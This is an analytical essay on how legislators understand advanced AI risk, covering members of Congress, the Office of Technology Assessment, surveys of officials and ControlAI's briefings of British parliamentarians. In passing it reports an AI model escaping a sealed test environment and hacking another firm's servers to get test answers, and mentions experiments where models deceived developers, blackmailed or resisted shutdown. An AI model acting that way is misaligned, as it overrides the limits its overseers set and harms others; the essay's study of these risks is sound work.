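The degree is better evidence that Beyer is curious about AI than that he fears it, because machine learning courses mainly teach students to build and train models. His one-in-a-thousand argument rests on trust in scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, and doesn't depend on anything he learned in his courses. He knows the usual replies, that AGI is a long way off and that people can always unplug a computer, and he has said he doesn't want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk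 seriously". That is a reason to distrust the people who make those replies, but it doesn't show that the replies are wrong. Sherman, who has no technical training, gave a more direct answer to the claim that a computer is easy to contain.

### Ted Lieu

Lieu has changed his emphasis more than once. In January 2023, he wrote that he was worried about biased facial recognition, a Tesla that had stopped suddenly in a tunnel, and algorithms that radicalised terrorists (*I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, Lieu 2023). He wanted a federal agency for AI and did not mention extinction, except perhaps in a vague closing reference to a "dystopian future". ChatGPT had written his opening paragraph. Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written in full, and his office promoted it as a historic first (*Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by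 Artificial Intelligence*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu 2023). An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that he mostly wanted publicity.

That May, Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing took little effort, but it associated him with a claim that many of his colleagues considered absurd.

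The claim then almost disappeared from his official work. He and Obernolte led a House task force that published a 273-page report on AI in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, praised much of the report but complained that it used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and did not discuss AI agents escaping human control. In April 2026 the two men introduced a bill based on the report. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as a package of more than 20 proposals on matters such as standards, research and support for workers.

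Lieu may have lost interest in the risk of extinction after signing the statement, or he may have left it out of the report because members of both parties had to agree on the contents and his co-chair thought the fear came from films. The second explanation is more charitable and fits what he did next. In July 2026 he and Moran introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Eight days earlier he had told an interviewer that AI had "accelerated much more quickly than I thought possible" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

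Lieu's reasons are now much more specific than they were in 2023. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into another company's servers to find the answers to its test. "It was just trying to finish its homework", he writes, and he argues that this should scare people more than malice would. If he sent his son to buy milk with too little money, he explains, the boy would come home without milk, but an AI agent fixed on its goal might rob a bank to make up the difference. This clearly describes one way to lose control of AI that doesn't require the system to be conscious or hostile.

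According to the same article, about a year earlier Lieu had asked an AI agent to pitch an article to the *Los Angeles Times*. He created a new email account for it because he couldn't predict what it would do with access to his real one. He made that choice in private, though the story has since become useful to him.

Party politics could also explain Lieu's position. He is the fourth-ranking House Democrat and, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), co-chairs the party's commission on AI. He has attacked Republican leaders for passing no AI safeguards. Both his article and the announcement of the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea. A politician who cared only about votes would have had good reason to write this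 bill in 2026, but much less reason to sign the extinction statement in 2023. That makes his signature stronger evidence of a considered view than it seemed at the time.

### Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley

Sanders came to the subject late. By January 2026 he had said that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people once thought, and by September he wanted to ban superintelligence. On 3 September the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had already introduced the ban, but a week later Solender quoted him as saying that he and Casar would introduce their legislation soon. The bill they unveiled on 23 September also included a pause on advanced AI and a new federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

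Sanders did not adopt the ban in response to the former Anthropic researcher whose warning alarmed Congress. The researcher posted that warning on 8 September, five days after the *Examiner*'s report.

A more plausible rival explanation is that Sanders has fitted AI into the argument he has made for most of his career. He promoted the bill as a way "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The attack on oligarchs could come from one of his speeches about banks or drug companies, but the concern about control is new, and it affects the remedy. If the only problem were that billionaires would own superintelligence, he could propose taxing it or putting it under public ownership. A complete ban makes more sense for someone who thinks nobody could control it.

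Sanders won another six-year term in 2024, at the age of 83, so he has little electoral reason to test a new issue, and the proposal carries little electoral risk for him. His statements cover only a few months, which is too short a period to judge whether his views are stable. It would be informative to see how he responded if a publicly owned laboratory, with strong unions and no billionaires, planned to build superintelligence.

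Hawley was suspicious of technology companies long before he took an interest in advanced AI. He published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Blumenthal read out Altman's warning, Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. By 2025 he was also attacking transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and had joined Blumenthal on a bill for federal testing of advanced AI.

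These statements are consistent, but fear of losing control of AI doesn't explain the consistency, since Hawley could have reached most of his positions without it. His objection to transhumanism would apply even if the technology worked exactly as its makers intended. His objection to the companies is that they have too much power over ordinary people, which would be just as true of a firm with perfectly safe AI. He may also believe that AI could escape control, and a bill on testing suggests that he takes the possibility seriously.

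In 2025 he broke with Republican leaders by opposing their attempt to stop states from regulating AI. This carried some political risk, although not much for a senator from a Republican state who would not face voters again until 2030. It is good evidence that he means what he says about technology companies. Sherman's early speeches are a useful comparison because Sherman also worried about engineered successors to humanity but had no company to blame.

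### What might explain the differences

| Member | Relevant training | Role that bears on AI | Represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman (D) | None; accountant and lawyer | Former chair of a nonproliferation subcommittee | Los Angeles |
| Foster (D) | Physics doctorate; neural networks in the 1990s | Former chair of a House task force on AI in finance | Chicago suburbs |
| Beyer (D) | Graduate study of machine learning while in office | Has been vice-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus | Northern Virginia |
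| Lieu (D) | Computer science degree | Co-chair of the House Democratic Commission on AI | Los Angeles County |
| Sanders (I) | None | Senior member of the Senate committee on health and labour | Vermont |
| Hawley (R) | None; lawyer | Senior member of a Senate subcommittee on technology | Missouri |

The January 2026 study inferred that people who know the technology fear it, because three of the members most concerned about AI safety, Foster, Lieu and Beyer, had technical backgrounds. But the study did not test this idea, since it started with worried members and then looked at their education. To test it, a researcher would have to start with every technically trained member and count how many are worried.

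That count would include Obernolte, who earned a graduate degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles in 1997. He is the only current member with an advanced degree in the subject, according to *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (May 2023), Obernolte cited that degree and his 30 years as a programmer before repeating his usual point about evil robots. Counting him, three of the four trained members are worried. The four are not a random sample of technically trained legislators, and even if they were, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

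The timing also doesn't fit well with training as the cause of members' concern. Foster and Lieu had their training for decades before they said much about losing control of AI. Beyer enrolled as a sitting member, so his interest probably led to the training. Sherman was the first to worry and had no such training. Training probably affects how members talk more than what they conclude. It helped Lieu explain without a script, in The New Republic's podcast *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, that older AI could pick out a photograph of a cat while newer AI can generate pictures of one.

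Committee seats give members chances to learn and to be heard. Sherman took his 25-year forecast from experts who testified to the Science Committee in 2003, and a subcommittee chair let him hold his own hearing. But he had already been giving his speech for three years by then. Members often ask for seats on committees that deal with subjects they care about, so the seat may be a result of the interest.

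The six constituencies have little in common, except that most are fairly safe for the member's party. A safe seat may matter more than local industry, since a member who is sure of re-election risks less by looking weird. Sherman doubted that districts would prompt early action, telling the House in June 2000 that Washington traditionally waited until a development threatened jobs in members' own districts before getting serious about it.

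Party seems to influence what members want to do about AI more than whether they worry about it. Sanders blames oligarchs, Hawley defends human nature and ordinary families against the technology industry, and Lieu criticises Republican leaders. Four of the six are Democrats, but that proportion is not meaningful because these are well-known cases and not a sample.

Staff influence is the hardest to see, because in most offices outsiders don't know who suggested what. But Sherman ignored his aides in 2000, which is strong evidence that the idea was his. Staff time also limits what a motivated member can do. Lieu wrote in 2023 that he and his aides had worked with outside experts for more than two years on a single bill about police use of facial recognition.

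### The staff shortage and the Office of Technology Assessment

Few congressional offices can spare anyone for that long. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages, which aides in other offices had to evaluate alongside their other issues. Hammond told Transformer that technical talent was scarce in Congress generally, "but especially on the right". Many of the people who understand AI best work for companies with a stake in the rules, at salaries Congress can't match.

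The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) once did some of this work. Congress created it in 1972, and it began operating in 1974. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the finished reports. The requesting committee received the full report, while other members could read a summary. House Speaker Newt Gingrich had the office closed in 1995 as part of a campaign for smaller government. Five years later, Sherman proposed creating "a panel of Einsteins" to advise lawmakers on machine intelligence.

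Supporters of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argue that companies now fill the gap it left. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be about 357 people. He works for the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer, though not all of it concerned AI. By comparison, the OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money.

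Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. This is some evidence that such an office can work quickly. It shows that the experts were ready, but not how many German legislators read the study or changed their minds.

The case against reviving the OTA is partly about cost and partly about design. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has argued for a revival, thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million a year and would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. The old OTA answered to committee heads, so a lone enthusiast such as Sherman could not have ordered a report himself. Congress could instead expand the Government Accountability Office's technology team, which has more than doubled in size since 2019. Kevin Kosar of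 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls that team "better than nothing" but doesn't consider it a full replacement. He adds that Congress could pay for whatever support it wanted, but that voters tend to think it already has too many staff.

Cost is the weaker objection, since $100 million is tiny beside the federal budget. The more serious objection is that expert advice mainly helps legislators understand the subject. Foster and Obernolte both understand how AI works but still disagree about how seriously to take the threat of AI takeover. A new OTA could have explained to both of them what the blackmail experiments did and did not establish, but it could not have settled how much of Congress's time a small chance of extinction deserves.

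Outside fellowships provide some of the missing expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's organisation trains mid-career conservative staff and helps run a network that takes senior policy-makers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics object that many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar considers the fellowships broadly useful, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for knowledge it could hire directly.

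Fellowships also make it harder to judge what a member believes. A fellow, like any aide, may have written the member's good questions, and may have arrived with firm opinions about how dangerous AI is. An observer can sometimes separate the fellow's knowledge from the member's by finding out when the fellow worked in the office. If the member's questions are just as good a year after the fellow left, the member probably learned something.

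## Surveys of officials and legislative staff

Members of Congress keep some of their views on advanced AI off the public record because they worry about how those views would look, and confidentiality reduces that worry. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, when asked whether they used AI, said they never or rarely did. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said on the record that "it helps to have experience using it". A House Democrat who spoke anonymously used an expletive in calling the situation absurd, and an unnamed Republican senator said that inexperience had contributed to colleagues' knee-jerk hostility to AI.

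Researchers can also use a survey to ask everyone the same question, including people who have said nothing in public. A survey could cover the 151 members missing from the January 2026 study, if they were willing to answer.

Most people on Capitol Hill who are invited to take a survey don't complete it. In 2023 the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) invited more than 2,700 senior aides, and 138 finished, a response rate of 5%. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* sent questionnaires to 8,485 people in 2017 and got 441 answers, also about 5%. It reported a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for possible differences between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose that 10% of aides follow advanced AI closely and that they are three times as likely as other aides to answer a survey about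 it. They would then make up 25% of the respondents, and sending out more questionnaires would not reduce the error.

Aides also answer on behalf of their bosses. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024) asked 148 senior aides, including press secretaries, whether the member they worked for supported a Biden administration policy. Aides can usually report a member's position on a current issue, but they can report much less reliably whether the member understands how people could lose control of an AI system.

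The third weakness is that respondents may make up an opinion on the spot, as some people do when asked about fictitious policies, and the wording of the question can then determine which opinion they give.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The most careful of the surveys is reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which covers elected officials of counties, cities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in surveys of local officials, drew random samples from its list of officials. It collected 524 complete responses between 1 April and 29 May 2022 and 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023, about six months before and six months after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier CivicPulse survey, which Horowitz and Khan used in *What influences attitudes about artificial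 intelligence adoption*, asked 690 local officials in October 2020 about particular uses of AI, such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery.

Hatz and colleagues asked officials what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050. Most officials expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), more political polarisation (59%), a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). Most also expected more innovation (62%) and better local transport and infrastructure (51%). Of the officials surveyed, 38% thought AI would make the national economy grow, 24% thought AI would make it decline, and 22% didn't know.

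Township officials rarely have reason to think about how AI affects the chance of a great-power war, and 24% of respondents said they didn't know. Some of the 56% who expected AI to make one more likely had probably not considered the question before the survey.

In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, 54% of officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI at that time. This measures confidence, which can be a bad guide to knowledge. Representative Neal Dunn, for example, told witnesses at a June 2025 hearing that he was no expert and then asked one of its best questions. Many local officials also had little reason to study AI, since 57% thought their government was unlikely to face decisions about it in the next few years.

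Support for government regulation of AI rose sharply between the waves. An early version of the paper by Hatz and colleagues gives the figures by party.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

Republicans went from minority to majority support in a year, and the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. These percentages may overstate how differently the parties moved. The regression in the published paper uses the full five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It shows a significant rise in agreement, but the size of the rise did not differ significantly between the parties. Democrats who already agreed may have come to agree strongly, which would raise their average score without changing the percentage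 who agree.

Support for regulation rose even though officials' expectations about particular harms and benefits did not change significantly. Officials may have become more pessimistic about AI overall. In the early version of the paper, the share who expected AI's total impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, but this is weaker evidence than the other results because the researchers also used that question in an experiment. If the shift is real, officials became more pessimistic about AI in general without becoming much more pessimistic about any specific effect, which looks more like a change of mood than the result of studying the subject. The two waves used separate samples, so nobody can tell whether any individual official changed their mind.

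These results describe local politicians in the first months of ChatGPT. No question mentioned AGI, extinction or loss of control. The closest was a proposal for regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% supported, though few people would want to be seen opposing it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* reports a later survey in which smaller governments wanted practical support, including help with writing a policy on AI use, simple training, and examples from places like their own.

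### Congressional aides

Congressional aides are much closer to federal law-making, but the survey evidence about them is thinner. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, an article on a website for aides, 57% of respondents to a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. Another 37% wanted only federal rules, 3% wanted only state rules, and 3% preferred presidential executive orders. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%). President Trump was then pushing for a federal law that would override state laws (preemption), so the result suggested that many Republican aides disagreed with him.

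HillFaith doesn't say how many aides responded or when it surveyed them. IFS's notice, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (3 February 2026), mentions 12,000 aides with an average age of 27, but those figures describe the whole workforce, not the respondents. Without the sample size, readers can't tell whether the most striking figure, 77% support for the federal-state hybrid among Republican women, is based on hundreds of aides or a dozen.

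Both articles describe the winning option as a "reasonable combination". If the aides saw that phrase, it probably led some of them to choose that option, because the wording of the other options included no praise.

The choice of options matters even more than the adjectives. Capitol Pulse also asked whether government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of aides chose government, including 96% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The parties were 19 points apart on this question, but looked the same when aides chose between levels of government. A reporter could therefore show agreement or disagreement among aides about AI by choosing which question to cite.

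The 86% figure is itself doubtful. HillFaith describes it as the average of the two party figures, and it is lower than the figures for both aides over 30 (88%) and younger aides (94%). A true overall share could be lower than both only if many aides had not given their age.

Capitol Pulse covered policy and, reportedly, aides' own use of AI. None of the published results concerns AGI. The policy answers don't show whether aides know about superintelligence, because an aide who has never heard of it can still have a firm opinion on whether Texas should be free to write its own AI laws.

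### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, did ask about AGI in a survey reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The institute invited 350 people, found through professional networks and earlier participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and each respondent received $150. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

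The Future of Life Institute funded the work and was a partner in it. The institute is a non-profit that has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, and this position might have influenced the choice of questions and which results were put first. There is no sign that it influenced the answers, some of which don't help the institute's case. Recruitment is a bigger concern, because busy people who give up most of an hour to answer questions about AI risk are likely to care about it already. Among the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent such people.

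Their definitions of "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" systems were slightly stricter than the usual ones, because a system had to match or significantly surpass humans in all domains, not nearly all.

| What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Year AGI-like systems emerge | Median best guess 2032; 80% said 2035 or earlier |
| Year AGI gives way to superintelligence | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
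| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most put it below 1% |

The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *AI and the Future of National Security* misreports 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to operate beyond human control. In the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. The share who thought loss of control more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, because the median was 33% and a quarter of respondents answered 75% or more. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's account of an event about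 the survey, Tkeshelashvili calls respondents "very confident" that AI will escape human control within ten years, although most of them thought it would probably not happen. A senator who repeated either claim in a speech would be repeating an error from a respectable source.

The typical respondent put the chance of humans losing control of AI within ten years at one in three, yet most put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. They may have believed that people could live fairly safely with AI that nobody controls, or they may have understood "outside human control" to include milder events, such as a program running unsupervised for a weekend. The estimates can't be used to distinguish between these explanations without respondents' reasons.

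A similar problem affects the survey's most quoted result, that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. The 61% is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 31% of all 111 respondents. Many of the other 55 also expressed a view, by saying they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Respondents most often said that officials underestimated the speed of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still". Others said that government had too few technical experts to test companies' products independently, so it relied on the companies to tell it what the products could do. Several thought that leaders overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated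 it in others. One complained that officials treated AI as a tool to buy when it was already changing how countries deter each other and how fast they must make decisions.

These complaints come from people who served for years inside government and are in a good position to make them. But the question was worded as if a gap existed, so someone who thought officials understood AI well had no natural way to say so. The respondents were also specialists judging mostly non-specialist colleagues, whose knowledge nobody tested, and specialists in any field tend to think that others neglect it.

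Only about 16 of the survey's respondents, 17% of those with government experience, had worked in Congress. That count combines members, aides and employees of support agencies such as the Government Accountability Office.

### The survey nobody has done

No published survey appears to measure what sitting members of Congress understand about AGI. The closest is the canvass by Otterbein and colleagues, which covered AI use and named most respondents. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used AI. His spokesperson later argued in a statement that people don't need to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. That is a fair point, since a member could understand deceptive AI from reading about experiments without ever opening a chatbot. Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia uses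 AI every day, but that doesn't show what he thinks about superintelligence either. The most relevant answer came from Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, who said she needed a "primer on AI", especially "with the scare that we have out there".

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policy-makers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, surveyed its members and announced that a super-majority opposed putting preemption into the annual defence bill.

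| Survey | Sitting members of Congress? | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | No | Effects and regulation of AI |
| Capitol Pulse | No, aides only | Who should regulate AI |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Few, if any | AGI, loss of control, military uses |
| Otterbein and colleagues | Yes, with governors | Personal use of AI |
| Penta Group | Possibly some | AI as a source of information |
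| Congressional Progressive Caucus | Yes, one group | Preemption |

YouGov polled British MPs in 2023, and only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). The caucus survey suggests that American legislators will also respond when a group they belong to surveys them. A bipartisan pair of members, or the Congressional AI Caucus, might get answers that a university could not.

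### Questions that would reveal more

Short knowledge questions are the most direct test of comprehension. For example, a survey could ask which of four events is a loss of control: Chinese hackers steal an American model, a criminal uses a chatbot to write a virus, a model gives bad medical advice, or a model copies itself to outside computers and its developers can't shut it down. Respondents who chose the first would be confusing loss of control with theft.

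Guessing inflates the score, but researchers can correct for it. If a share *k* of members know the answer and the rest guess at random among four options, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. So if 40% answer correctly, only 20% know the answer. A "don't know" option reduces guessing, and a question about an invented AI bill would identify people who claim knowledge they don't have.

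Members would dislike taking a quiz, and many would hand it to an aide or look up the answers. Penta Group's finding suggests that some would ask a chatbot. Interviewing members in person, as IST did with some respondents, could prevent this but might make them more anxious to impress.

Probability estimates are useful when respondents also have to explain them. After asking for the chance that people lose control of AI by 2050, an interviewer could ask how it would most likely happen and what evidence would halve the estimate. Two members who both answer 10% might have quite different views, one based on experiments in which models resisted being replaced and the other on a film. The interviewer could also check that respondents don't rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by then, since extinction would be such a catastrophe. IST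 used different end dates for its two questions, so this simple check can't be applied to its results.

A list experiment is designed for members who hide what they think, a problem neither method above solves. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups and ask each person how many items on a list worry them, but not which ones. One group's list has three ordinary items, such as airport delays, rural roads and drug prices, and the other group's list adds "AI systems escaping human control". If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 1.7, about 30% of the second group must be worried about AI, though nobody has had to admit it. If only 15% say so when asked directly, roughly half of the worried people are hiding it.

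The protection fails for anyone who is worried about all four items, because a count of four reveals their answer to each one, so researchers choose ordinary items that few people would all pick. The larger drawback is imprecision. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 30 points with 138 respondents, the number the Congressional Management Foundation reached, compared with about 8 points for a direct question. Even if all 535 members took part, the margin would be about 15 points. List experiments are therefore better suited to the thousands of congressional aides than to members, and they can't identify any individual's view.

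Researchers could instead ask members what they think their colleagues believe. A member who won't admit to fearing superintelligence may readily estimate how many others fear it. If 30% of members are privately worried but the average member guesses 5%, many are probably keeping quiet because they think they are nearly alone. Kuran described how this situation can precede a sudden cascade of public statements.

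They may well be wrong, because people in Congress misjudge even groups they have strong reasons to understand. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked senior aides what share of their own constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district or state. The aides were systematically mistaken. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors, and aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

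Both errors could easily affect estimates of what colleagues think about AI. An aide who hears mainly from AI companies might conclude that hardly anyone in Congress fears losing control of AI, while an aide who personally fears it might assume the fear is widespread. Researchers should therefore treat a guess about colleagues as evidence only of how the respondent sees Congress until they can compare it with the colleagues' own confidential answers.

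Senior congressional aides may be right that AI is a low priority for voters, but it is untested whether they know how many voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior aides expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, and 11% thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before the end of its term. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 voters in May and June 2026, in which 6% named AI as one of their top two issues but 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Punchbowl could ask aides to estimate the extinction figure in its next canvass. A member whose office guessed 3% would learn how common the belief is and that their staff had underestimated it.

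## What happens when legislators are briefed

A survey can record what legislators already think about advanced AI, but someone who briefs them can also see what they do with new information. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has briefed well over a hundred British parliamentarians and published several accounts of the results.

### The British briefings

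ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, so its advisers wrote to parliamentarians and kept writing until they got an answer. By mid-May 2025 they had met more than 70 lawmakers, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). Just over a third were members of the elected House of Commons (MPs), and about as many were members of the unelected House of Lords (peers). The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A briefing took about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attended.

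By February 2026, 140 introductory briefings had taken place. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone.

García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the first group were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used ChatGPT now and then for small tasks. An aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". The estimate is one adviser's impression, not a test result, and it concerns AI in general. But the conversations García Martínez describes suggest that many legislators could not have stated the argument about superintelligence correctly. One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Many were surprised to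 hear that when a model deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to.

García Martínez expected meetings with Labour and Conservative members to feel quite different, but found that party mattered less than personal background. A computer science degree, an interest in environmental problems that require international cooperation, or a child working in technology each made a difference.

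The advisers had little authority of their own, so they began by showing parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which Lieu had also signed, and letting them read the list of names. Some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates". The advisers then described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers, and compared AI with bridges and medicines, which companies must prove safe before the public uses them. They also brought press articles and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. They kept their explanations simple enough to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", and ended by asking for a signature.

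In the United States, ControlAI has mostly met aides. Its web page on its American work says it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff", which could be misread as over 100 members. An assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives a more detailed count. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff met 18 members of Congress, as well as aides at more than 90 offices. Those 18 are about 3% of Congress, and the aides may not have passed on what they learned to the members they work for.

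### What a signature shows

The British statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialised AI but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third urges the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

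A parliamentarian could sign the statement without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The first paragraph is true whether or not the experts are right. The second makes a claim of its own, but it doesn't define superintelligence or specify how it would cause harm, so someone who feared only a hostile country's superintelligence could agree with it. A Labour MP who signed the third would be asking the government to keep its promise. The statement doesn't mention a ban, which is ControlAI's main policy, so signing it doesn't show support for one.

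García Martínez calls taking a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. Signing publicly shows that they are willing to let others know their position. It is much weaker evidence that they understand the issue, because nobody tested them afterwards and they may have learned about it only from a single meeting with an advocate.

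Signing was risky, at least at first. When ControlAI showed the draft to several MPs and aides, they predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first few signatories risked looking foolish, so their signatures are evidence of some belief or concern. A parliamentarian who signed after a hundred colleagues had, and after *The Guardian* had covered the campaign, risked much less, so that signature is weaker evidence.

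García Martínez also observes that parliamentarians are polite and avoid confrontation, and therefore treats signatures as more reliable than compliments. But parliamentarians could also sign out of politeness, because it is awkward to refuse someone who has just spent 45 minutes helping them.

ControlAI could have learned more by calling signatories three months later and asking them to explain to a skeptic how people could lose control of an AI system. Ideally, the caller would raise an objection that the briefing had not covered. The advisers chose lines that were easy to remember, so a signatory who said that AI is grown and not built might only be recalling the meeting.

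### Why the sign-up rate rose

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed the statement. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when ControlAI met them went on to sign. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, also puts the rate at about one in two.

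The later meetings must have gone much better than the early ones to raise the average that far. The 125 signatures came from just over 160 meetings. If each meeting was with one new person, a 48.5% signing rate gives about 78 signatures. Roughly 23 of those came from the first 70 meetings, which leaves 55 from the next 90, a rate of about 60%.

The same arithmetic suggests that around 47 of the 125 signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Some replied to an email, and others had decided before the meeting began. The true number could differ, because some meetings were follow-ups and some may have included several politicians. But a large minority of signatories may have signed without hearing ControlAI's full argument.

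Practice probably improved the briefings. Some early contacts may also have signed months later, after more reminders. García Martínez emphasises a third cause, which is that once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. By this account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and growth was then steady until the introductions began. This closely resembles Kuran's model, in which people speak up because others have. If this explains most of the rise, the rate went up mainly because signing became less risky, and the later signatories may have understood no more than those who refused in 2025.

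The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. Those who ignored the emails were probably less curious or more hostile, and introductions from supporters would tend to lead to sympathetic colleagues. ControlAI therefore could not expect half of Parliament to sign even if it met everyone.

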